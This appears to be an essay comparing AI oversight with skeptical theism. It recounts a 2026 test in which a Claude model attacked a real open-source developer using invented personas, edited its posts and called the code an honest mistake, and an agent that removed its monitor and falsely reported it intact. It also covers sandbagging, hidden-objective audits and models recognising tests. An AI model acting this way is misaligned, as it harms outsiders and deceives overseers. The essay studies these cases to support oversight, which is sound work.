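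If the port's system reports that it is keeping a berth free for a ship due two days early, the harbour master can check the ship's position. Even if the ship is early, the system might have had another reason for its decision. *Position* (2026) describes testing this by changing the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The harbour master could run the system again with the early ship removed from the forecast. If the system still leaves the berth empty, the ship wasn't the deciding factor. If it fills the berth, he has good evidence that the explanation was true, provided that the system doesn't treat the rerun as a test and behave differently.

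A true explanation can still describe a bad reason. An agent that removes its monitor might truthfully write that the monitor was slowing it down. The engineer would then know why the agent removed the monitor and have good reason to restore it.

Some explanations are evidence even if nobody can check them, because a misaligned system would struggle to fake them or have no reason to. A model that writes "Let's hack" before altering a test is probably about to cheat, since a model doing honest work would almost never write that. Reassuring statements are much weaker evidence, because honest and deceptive models would both make them.

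Faking its reasoning can also be harder for a model on hard tasks. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. A model that needs its written steps to solve a difficult problem has less room to write a false account. Switching off a monitor may take only one line of code, so a model can easily do that without writing down why. An overseer therefore has more reason to trust the reasoning behind a long proof than that behind a simple but dangerous action. This reason will weaken if models learn to solve hard problems without writing out the steps.

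A deceptive, all-powerful God could give any sign or explanation as easily as an honest one could. People also cannot check a promise of eternal life in advance, so a believer who trusts it has to rely on independent grounds for thinking that God would not deceive people about it.

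## Tests, inspection and checkable results

The harbour master can test his scheduling system by rerunning it without the early ship, and he doesn't have to trust any of the system's statements to do so. Overseers have several kinds of evidence like this that nobody has about God. They can change a system's inputs and run it again, examine its internal workings, or check its work with a tool they trust more.

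### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026 the UK's AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve hidden data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it left the internet open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

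In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the simulated network by the permitted routes and identified a piece of open-source software as a possible way in. The software's developer had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code and used several invented people to press the developer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to put the code back. The project never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

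This had at least three possible explanations. Mythos 5 might have believed in good faith that the developer was a character in the exercise, since it referred to its targets as "personas". It might have thought the exercise required the attack. Some of AISI's instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, although AISI says the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Or Mythos 5 might have cared more about finishing the task than about whom it harmed. In its first report, AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

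One way to choose between these explanations was to give Mythos 5 better information and watch it decide again, which nobody could do with the PocketOS agent.

### Replaying the attack with better information

An agent on a long job produces more text than it can process at once, so it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made such a summary of everything Mythos 5 had done until just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as characters, then added up to 16 clarifications. They clarified, for example, that the developer's account was much older than the exercise, that the developer was not an authorised target, that the attack would affect real people, and that it wouldn't lead to the hidden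 data.

The researchers then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, while a second AI system imitated the internet so that nothing could reach a real person. In all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 went on with the attack, counting replays in which it only prepared one. When they stopped and asked it about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. In 25 more replays, they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it attacked in three of them.

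If Mythos 5 had originally attacked because of an honest mistake about the developer, the attacks should have become rarer as the clarifications accumulated. They didn't, which makes that explanation much less probable. An explicit order not to attack did have a large effect, so Mythos 5 could be deterred. The direct prohibition seems to have influenced it much more than the information that attacking would hurt someone.

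However, nobody could be hurt in a replay, and a model might have attacked because it noticed this. Only 9% of Mythos 5's replays showed it considering whether its tool results were simulated, but models can recognise a test without writing about it. This explanation would also have to account for why the model, when asked, so often answered that a real person would be harmed. The researchers found the explanation plausible enough for GPT-6 Astra that they left that model out of their main comparison.

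Five of the other models the researchers compared also often attacked in situations where, by their own answers, an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

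### How Mythos 5 justified itself

The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project as a sign that the developer was an AI or a planted target, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of an artificial world, although Anthropic released Mythos 5 that year.

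In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that responsible organisers would never direct an agent to attack a stranger, so the developer couldn't be a stranger. Theists argue similarly that a good God would not permit pointless suffering, so the fawn's suffering must have had a point. Rowe accepted this as a legitimate reply to his argument, provided that the theist has independent grounds for believing in God. Mythos 5 had good grounds for thinking well of the organisers, but it also assumed that they had planned for the attack, even though it had found the developer by searching the internet. A theist can say that nothing happens without God's permission, whereas AISI had no such control over its agents.

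In the replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn, and it answered more often that the developer was simulated as the attack went on. They then had Opus 5 assess what Mythos 5 had observed. In 18 of the 25 replays, Opus 5 judged that the observations were evidence against any connection between the developer and the exercise. It judged them neutral in six and evidence for a connection in one. By Bayes' rule, Mythos 5's confidence that the developer was simulated should usually have fallen instead of rising. Opus 5 is not a neutral judge, since the same company made it, but the researchers also found that Mythos 5's answers kept using the same bad arguments, and used more of them as the attack went on.

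They call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks, but they had no access to the training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

A model might sincerely believe a conclusion that it reached in this way, just as a person can convince himself that a wallet on the pavement has no owner. It is then hard to distinguish a mistake from a bad aim. An overseer cares whether better information would fix the problem, and for Mythos 5 it mostly didn't. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats respecting limits as part of being aligned. By that standard, or by the definition used here, the model was misaligned in this situation. There is little sign that it had secret plans of its own. It is more like the shortcut-taker that Ana worried about than Ben's careful deceiver,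 except that it worked hard to deceive the developer.

### How experiments changed Anthropic's view

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

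Its researchers had rerun the incidents from different points with edited evidence. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside systems had installed it. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

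The researchers also showed each piece of evidence Mythos 5 had seen during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. They had the same abilities and saw the same evidence, and the main difference was that they had no attack to finish. This counts strongly against the explanation that Mythos 5 couldn't tell the system was real.

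The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were different. It had attacked a company it knew was real, but it assumed the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. It was reckless because it had almost never questioned its assumption, but its behaviour looks more like a mistake that better information could correct.

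The third case involved a research model that Anthropic uses internally. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that the internet was a replica, and attacked. It stopped as soon as it realised its error. From that single run, an overseer would conclude that the model was well-meaning but mistaken. When Anthropic reran the incident, the model carried on attacking in most of the runs, so stopping the first time may have been luck. All three models had attacked real targets, and an overseer who had only the original records could easily have misjudged each of them.

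Anthropic later replayed the AISI incident as well. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The other models faced the same instructions and obstacles, so the situation alone can't explain what Mythos 5 did.

### Whether newer models are better

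Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common this behaviour is. Each scenario included a hacking challenge and an outside party that the model might attack. They ran every scenario at least twice per model, and when a model did not attack, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
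|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but an overseer should feel better about Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same disposition might go through with it. The rates for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as the models became more capable.

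AISI and Anthropic disagree about why Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Anthropic thinks better training may be responsible. Some experimental evidence supports this, since adding more alignment training to a model reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is better evidence than comparing two released models, which differ in many ways. But a model might also learn from such training to recognise tests of biased reasoning.

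The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's own imitation of the package incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models tried to deliver an attack in at most 1% of runs. In Anthropic's version, they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 had made the same statement when it was false, so AISI recommends that evaluators not dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model called it a simulation.

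Experiments of this kind work well for explaining an incident afterwards, but they did not predict this one. Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before release but had no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

### Looking for hidden aims inside a model

Engineers can also read every number inside a model and follow every calculation it performs, though they usually don't know what the numbers mean. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the package incident and found signs that the model was sometimes less sure than its written statements suggested. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and the reruns are more persuasive.

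As with any noseeum inference, an inspection that finds nothing is good evidence that nothing is there only if the inspectors would probably have found it. With an AI, researchers can measure how often inspectors find a hidden aim by planting one and counting how many of them detect it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether investigators could discover a language model's hidden aim. Developers often train language models using a reward model, an automated grader that scores their answers. The researchers gave a language model invented documents about such graders' quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, so it seems to have acquired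 the general aim of getting high scores from the graders. Four teams who knew nothing about this aim examined the model. Three of them, who had access to its internal workings and training data, worked out what the aim was. The fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not.

When people plant an aim in an AI and have inspectors look for it, they can count how often the inspectors miss it, because they know what they planted. An estimate from past cases leaves out anything inspectors never found. Philosophers' ability to find God's reasons can't be tested this way, because nobody can plant a divine reason in the world.

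Automated inspection has done less well than human teams. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an AI investigator found the planted aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it could combine the findings of many parallel investigations. If an inspection detects a hidden aim with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds that there is no hidden aim by 1/(1 − *d*). An overseer who starts with a probability of 0.9 that her model has no hidden aim should raise it after a clean result to about 0.91 if *d* is 0.13, to 0.94 if *d* is 0.42, and to 0.97 if *d* is 0.75, the rate for the human teams.

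The 0.75 comes from four teams and one model, so it is only a rough guide. The teams also knew there was probably something to find, whereas an overseer usually doesn't. An aim that researchers plant over a few weeks may also be easier to spot than one that develops during ordinary training. *AuditBench* (2026), which collects 56 models with planted behaviours, found that success varied a great deal with how researchers had planted them. It also found that several tools that worked well on their own gave an AI investigator little help.

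Inspectors may do worse still against models that hide what they can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at AISI describe a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed. A second team couldn't reliably tell which, even with access to the models' internal activity.

A positive finding, such as the plan to deceive a grader that Anthropic's tool picked up, is usually much stronger evidence than a blank result. Donnelly's team knew that their methods had missed something only because they had planted it themselves. An overseer who got the same blank result from an ordinary model might have been reassured.

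### Proofs that nobody has to take on trust

Sometimes an overseer can ignore a system's aims and check what it has produced. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The models proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As a table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate its permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

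The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step in a formal language, and a small core program accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a different statement. But the statement and definitions are far shorter than the proof, and experts can read them without following the argument.

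A false theorem has almost no chance of passing this check, whether an aligned model, a treacherous model or a student wrote the proof. Mathematicians can therefore be nearly certain of the result even if they don't know the model's aims. For the same reason, the proof gives them almost no evidence about those aims. A model trying to help mathematicians and a model trying to gain power by impressing people would both have to produce a correct proof.

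Few things that AI agents do can be checked as reliably as Lean checks a proof. Human reviewers caught the malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted in July, but AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. An attacker can wear down or mislead a reviewer, as Mythos 5 tried to do with its invented supporters, but neither tactic can get a bad step past Lean.

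There is no agreed way to check answers to other questions, including many that matter for overseeing AI. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges. A 60% score is about 55 of the 92 labels, and random guessing would match at least that many roughly one time in 25. In November Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test with three newer models, and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it.

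If the best model in the original test prefers one proposal, the odds that the experts prefer it too are only 1.5 to 1. For a human judge the odds are about 3.3 to 1, which is still far from proof. The experts' preferences are also opinions, so a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right, and the overseer couldn't easily find out. She also couldn't tell from a poor score whether a model lacked judgement or was choosing not to use it. She can accept a proof from a system she distrusts, but if she asks the same system which safety research her company should fund, she has to decide how far to trust it.

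### An AI that could explain evil

According to *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God*, an AI able to settle the problem of evil would be as hard for us to understand as the world it explained. We couldn't follow its reasons any more than we can follow God's.

The proofs about VP and VNP show that we can sometimes check a result even when its author is opaque to us. An AI might write out an argument that the fawn's suffering was justified, and Lean could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises. But the argument would need the premise that some good outweighed days of agony and could not exist without it. No program can check a premise like that, so we would have to judge it ourselves or trust the AI.

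We might be able to judge an AI's explanation of why God would allow the fawn's suffering. A chess beginner can often see that a combination wins once somebody shows her the moves, even if she could never have found it herself. Perhaps an AI could similarly point out a connection between the suffering and some good that we would recognise at once. But if Wykstra is right about how far God's understanding exceeds ours, we wouldn't recognise the justifying good even after the AI described it, and our only reason to accept the explanation would be our trust in the AI.

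## Deciding whether to allow an action nobody can explain

A theist who can't explain the fawn's suffering has to decide what to believe about God, but she has no say in whether God allows it. An AI's overseer often has to decide whether to allow what it proposes. When the port's scheduling system proposes to leave a berth empty, the harbour master can accept the plan or overrule it, and if he does nothing the berth stays empty. Skeptical theism is a view about what our ignorance allows us to conclude, so he could accept all of it and still have to decide whether to overrule the plan.

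An overseer should sometimes stop an action even when she reasonably believes that the agent has a good reason for it. For example, she may be 95% sure that an agent has a good reason to delete a file. She should still stop the deletion if it would save only ten minutes and the file might be the only copy of the company's customer records.

### How probable a good reason has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the action is good, *B* the benefit if it is good and *L* the loss if it is bad, both compared with stopping it. An overseer who allows the action can expect to gain *pB* and lose (1 − *p*)*L*. If she stops it, she gains and loses nothing. Allowing it is better only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

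*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

To justify allowing the action, the probability that it is beneficial must be above 0.5 if the loss would equal the benefit, and above 0.9 if the loss would be nine times the benefit.

Ana gave one unexplained action a 0.33 probability of being good, and Ben gave it 0.46. Even an overseer certain that her system was aligned would give it only 0.5, because half of an aligned system's unexplained actions in that example were honest mistakes. Suppose the action would save 100 hours of work if it is good.

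| Loss if the action is bad | Probability needed | Ana (0.33) | Ben (0.46) | Certain of alignment (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 0.20 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 70 hours | 0.41 | Stop | Allow | Allow |
| 95 hours | 0.49 | Stop | Stop | Allow |
| 300 hours | 0.75 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

When a bad action would waste 300 hours, even an overseer with no doubts about her system's aims should stop it. A nurse isn't accusing a surgeon of anything by stopping him from opening the left knee when the chart lists the right one. Companies would do well to treat stopping an AI agent the same way, because staff who think it means calling the agent misaligned will wait for more evidence than they need.

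The loss may also depend on why the action is bad. Suppose the loss is 100 hours for an honest mistake or a shortcut, but 10,000 for a bad action by a careful deceiver, because that would be a step towards something much worse. Ana should then allow the action only if the benefit is more than about 260 hours, and Ben only if it is more than about 610. Ben needs a larger benefit because he gives a deceiver a probability of about 2.3%, compared with Ana's 0.2%, and a deceiver could do so much damage. This outweighs his greater trust in his system and his greater confidence that this action is good.

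Stopping an action can do harm too. If an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, stopping it might leave some patients' records in neither system. If stopping causes harm *S*, the required probability falls to (*L* − *S*) / (*L* + *B*). An overseer should raise any doubts about such a job before it starts.

### Asking first, and undoing later

Most overseers can also wait and ask questions. Waiting has drawbacks, but it is worthwhile if the answers could change the decision.

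Suppose Ana would lose 300 hours if the action were bad, so she should allow it only if the probability that it's good is at least 0.75. If her system gives a plausible explanation that she can't check, that probability rises from 0.33 to 0.43. She should still stop the action, so asking gained her nothing. If she can check the explanation as thoroughly as in the earlier example and it passes, the probability rises to 0.94 and she should allow the action. The chance of getting an explanation that passes is about 32%. Averaged over all possible results, asking and checking is worth about 24 hours of work to her, so she should do it if it takes less time than that.

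An action that people can undo is easier to allow if they would notice that it needed undoing. Suppose Ana could reverse a bad action with 10 hours of work and has a 90% chance of noticing it in time. Her expected loss from a bad action falls from 300 hours to 39, and the probability of a good action that she needs falls to 0.28, so she can allow it without asking anything. If her chance of noticing is only 50%, the expected loss is 155 hours and she needs a probability of 0.61. Putting back the monitor that the OpenAI agent removed may have been a small job, but the agent told the programmer that the monitor was still there, which made anyone less likely to put it back.

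An overseer has no time for any of this with an agent as fast as the one at PocketOS, so she has to decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. She might let an agent edit trial files freely, since she can restore them from a copy, but require a person's approval before it deletes a storage volume. Approving a deletion is also safer if the hosting provider keeps every deleted volume for a week.

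### The moral paralysis objection

Theists can't stop God from acting, but they do have to decide whether to prevent evils that God has so far permitted. Danaher imagines you finding a small child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding heavily and close to death. Nearly everyone thinks you should untie the child and call an ambulance. But a skeptical theist has to admit that, for all she knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good. The philosopher Scott Sehon, whom Danaher quotes, concludes that she "should have no confidence in her moral judgments". The critics agree that you should rescue the child, and they hope skeptical theists will give up a view that makes rescue seem doubtful.

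The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two arguments that often go by this name. The first is aimed at skeptical theists who believe in God. They think God has a justifying reason for every evil he permits, which sets *p* at 1 in the rule above, so they seem to have a reason never to interfere. The second argument doesn't depend on believing in God. If we know too little about good and evil to judge whether God should have prevented something, perhaps we also know too little to judge whether we should, in which case we can't give *p* a value.

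Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, press the argument from ignorance against Bergmann. When we decide to help the child, we rely on a noseeum inference, concluding that there is no good reason to leave the child there because we can find none. They argue that if Bergmann's doubts about our knowledge of value are strong enough to block Rowe's noseeum inference, they also block ours and so disrupt ordinary moral reasoning. In a later restatement, Almeida and Oppy rewrite Bergmann's first thesis to make the parallel explicit. Their version is that we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of those that might justify human beings in permitting evils that we normally think we must prevent.

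The argument needs only a modest duty to prevent such an evil when we can without endangering anyone or spending extravagantly. It also allows theists a reply. Someone with independent grounds for believing in God may infer that God has reasons she can't see, and may believe God has guaranteed those reasons have no bearing on what she should do. But this reply requires belief in God, while skeptical theists want an argument that an atheist could accept too.

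An overseer would be paralysed in the first way if she thought her system had a good reason for everything it did. She could justify that belief only if she were certain that the system was aligned and also thought that it never made mistakes, because even an aligned system can be wrong.

The argument from ignorance is a more serious problem for her. If she can't roughly estimate the probability that an action is good, she can't apply the rule. She could instead compare the worst outcomes, which are losing *B* if she stops a good action and losing *L* if she allows a bad one. That would protect her from disasters, but it would also stop many useful actions just because they might go badly wrong. It's better to estimate the probability from similar past cases, which she can often do.

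Danaher warns that if we take Bostrom's treacherous turn seriously, a "paralysing suspicion" may affect all our dealings with AI. But even an overseer who strongly suspects her system can let it correct the spelling in a report that she will read anyway, because a bad correction would do very little harm. The system might be trying to win her trust, but that will hurt her only if she later gives it a more dangerous task, and she can refuse to do that.

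### Three replies and an overseer's version of each

Michael Bergmann and Michael Rea reply that God has commanded people to help one another. A theist who finds the child can act on that command without working out which outcome would be best overall. Critics ask how she knows what God has commanded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that religious texts contain many supposed commands that most believers don't follow. If a believer rejects a rule against cooking a goat in its mother's milk because she sees no reason why God would make it, she is making another noseeum inference.

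The engineer gets her orders from her employer, not from the AI agent whose reasons she can't see. If her employer tells her to restore any monitor that an agent removes, she can do so without knowing why the agent removed it. If she doubts that the order is real, she can call the person who gave it. Bergmann and Rea's reply therefore works better for her than for the theist, unless her company lets the AI write the rules for its own oversight.

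David Anderson replies that the objection misrepresents skeptical theism. He relies on a distinction Wykstra drew in 1984 between goods that depend on an evil actually happening and goods that depend only on God's not preventing it. For example, a parent who could force her daughter to do her homework, and so prevent an embarrassing mark, may leave the choice to her daughter so that she becomes more responsible. The bad mark itself serves no purpose, and it would be better if the girl chose to do the homework. God may similarly leave it to people to rescue the child in the woods, in which case someone who unties the child isn't spoiling God's plan.

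Something similar can be true of an AI that doesn't intervene. A system that notices a suspicious payment might leave the decision to the accountant so that she stays in charge of the books. If she blocks the payment, she hasn't frustrated the system's purpose in leaving the decision to her. But the OpenAI agent removed its monitor. If the removal would have done any good, an engineer who blocked it would have prevented that good. Overseers mostly have to judge what an AI does rather than what it allows, so they can't use Anderson's distinction to show that stopping a good action does no harm.

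Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that skeptical theism doesn't add to our doubt about what we ought to do, whichever kind of moral theory is true. On some theories, what we ought to do depends on facts we often can't know, such as all the consequences of our actions. If one of those theories is true, we should often be unsure what to do whether or not we accept skeptical theism. On other theories, our duties depend on facts we usually can know, and then skeptical theism gives us no reason to be unsure what to do.

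This reply isn't fully convincing on the first kind of theory. If a person expects the unforeseen consequences of rescuing the child and of walking past to balance out, she can decide based on the agony she sees. But if she believes that a being who knows all the consequences has so far chosen not to intervene, she has some reason to think they don't balance out. She could then use Anderson's distinction to argue that God may be leaving the rescue to her.

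The overseer's rule belongs with the second kind of theory because it uses the probabilities she has when she decides. If she follows it and stops an action that would have turned out well, she has still decided correctly. But she can often learn more by reading a log or asking a colleague, and if she skips a quick check that might have changed her mind, her ignorance does little to excuse her.

Some skeptical theists, including Bergmann, also answer Almeida and Oppy by saying that we may know the goods relevant to human choices well enough, even if we know only a few of those relevant to God's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that they haven't developed this answer at length and that some critics doubt it will succeed. The goods relevant to an aligned AI's choices can differ much less from those relevant to ours, because what counts as aligned already depends on what people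 would endorse. The harbour master may not know about the silt under a berth, but he doesn't need to learn of a new kind of good to see why silt is a reason to keep ships away.

### Theodicies and the rights of a creator

If an overseer can't find a good reason for an AI's action, she might look to theodicies for the kinds of reason the AI could have had. An AI is easier to excuse than God, because it often lacks the power to get a good result any other way. A maintenance agent might delete old log files because the disk will be full in a minute and it has no authority to buy more space. Someone with more power could have avoided the loss. Reasons like this are much less mysterious than God's would be, and an engineer can check how full the disk was.

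In Hick's theodicy, people develop virtues by facing real difficulties. An AI tutor that lets a pupil struggle with an equation before helping her is a fairly close parallel. However, the pupil or her parents can choose such a tutor and tell it to stop if she is in tears, whereas nobody chooses to be born into a world with forest fires. The parallel also depends on the harm being small and falling mostly on the person who benefits. Letting a pupil fail her final exams to build her character would need a stronger justification.

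Some theists add that God has special rights over us as our creator. Swinburne argues that God gives us life and everything good in it, and so has a right, like a parent's but greater, to let us suffer for a time for someone else's benefit. Even if this argument works for God, it doesn't extend to an AI system, which didn't create the people it might harm. At most the system is their benefactor, as the port's scheduler is when it saves a shipping company a week's delay. Being a benefactor doesn't give it a similar right, just as saving a thousand lives doesn't give a surgeon the right to try a dangerous experiment on the next patient.

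If making something gives the maker rights over it, an AI developer's rights over its system would support its authority to correct the system or shut it down. How far those rights go may depend on whether the system's own interests matter morally. Microsoft holds that its models are not conscious and rejects the idea that they might be entitled to rights, while Anthropic describes itself as "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. Neither view gives a developer rights over people it didn't make, such as the open-source developer whom Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked.

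The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams, like Murphy, avoids the need for such rights by denying that God has obligations to us. Even if a machine can't owe anybody anything, as many people think, the people who deploy an AI are still responsible for what it does, just as the engineers who built a bridge and the city that opened it have obligations to the people who cross it. The deployers have just as much reason to stop an action that will probably hurt someone as they would if the AI had duties of its own.

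### The case for deference

Stopping an unexplained action also carries a risk, though all this may make it look safe. If the action was good, stopping it loses the benefit, and the loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees what would have happened. A port would notice a collision, but if it overrules its scheduler, it may never learn that it kept 20 ships waiting unnecessarily.

Stopping every unexplained action also loses more benefit as systems become more capable. Suppose Ana gets a newer system that, if aligned, makes honest mistakes on 0.1% of tasks instead of 1%, and takes good actions that nobody can explain on 5% instead of 1%. If her other figures stay the same, the probability that an unexplained action is good rises from 0.33 to 0.82. She needs a probability of 0.75 when a good action gains 100 hours and a bad one loses 300, so she should now allow the action. Over 1,000 tasks,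 she can expect about 45 good unexplained actions, gaining 4,500 hours, and about 10 bad ones, losing 3,000. Stopping them all would therefore leave her about 1,500 hours worse off than allowing them. With the old system, stopping them all would have left her about 4,500 hours better off.

That is a good argument for deferring to some systems, and an overseer who ignores it will waste more and more of what those systems could do. However, a misaligned system can also do more damage if it is more able. If a bad action by the newer system would lose 3,000 hours while the benefit of a good one stayed at 100, Ana would need a 0.97 probability that the action is good, and should stop it after all. If the benefit had also grown tenfold, she would again need only 0.75. The case for deference gets stronger only if the odds that an action is good rise faster than the ratio of possible loss to possible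 benefit.

An overseer can therefore defer to a system on some decisions and not others. The harbour master may reasonably let his scheduler leave a berth empty for reasons he can't follow, once ships have waited less in the weeks when the port took the scheduler's advice. One bad decision will delay a few ships, and he will see the delay. The same record wouldn't justify letting the scheduler switch off the alarm that warns ships of a collision.

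### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for its own models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model is supposed to fail a task if finishing it would mean breaking a rule. Any breach counts as a failure even if the model finishes the task, a provision that Reuters connects with concern about AI going to dangerous lengths to complete its work.

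Much of the draft resembles the threshold rule. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must weigh the risk of enabling harm against the risk of needlessly refusing legitimate requests. They should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, and how many people it might affect. But the draft's requirements for human control don't allow this weighing. A model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must not give itself more access, get round the restrictions of its environment, hide traces of its actions from human auditors, or keep working after its authorisation has expired. Operators and users can't override these requirements, and in effect no probability of a good reason is high enough to justify breaking them.

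Microsoft says, in a passage quoted by Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*, that it is building something useful and safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability". Suppose a monitor keeps crashing a program, so an agent has a good reason to remove it. Under the draft, the agent would still have to leave the monitor in place and report the problem. It would lose a few minutes if an engineer were at her desk, but it might lose the whole night's work if it were running overnight.

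A fixed rule is easier to defend here than a calculation, because the model itself would do the calculation. In the replays of AISI's incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly produced bad arguments for continuing its attack. A model that reasons like that could use any exception for good reasons to justify any action. Actions that weaken oversight also make it harder to notice and undo whatever the model does next, so they are more harmful than they look.

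The incident also shows that failing a task can do little harm. Under Microsoft's draft, a model should stop once the permitted routes fail and report that it couldn't finish. If Mythos 5 had done this, AISI would have had an incomplete test and a complaint about its faulty instructions, but the model would not have tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code.

In other settings, following the draft could have much worse consequences. A hospital agent might come across signs of a dangerous drug error in records it has no permission to open. Under the draft, it couldn't give itself access to confirm the error, though it could alert a doctor. The hospital can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which records the agent may open in an emergency. Microsoft also acknowledges that some authorised organisations, such as those working on cyber defence, may need capabilities that its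 ordinary settings don't provide. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Microsoft asked in its consultation how to keep accelerating progress while maintaining the necessary safety constraints, and called this perhaps the most important question of all.

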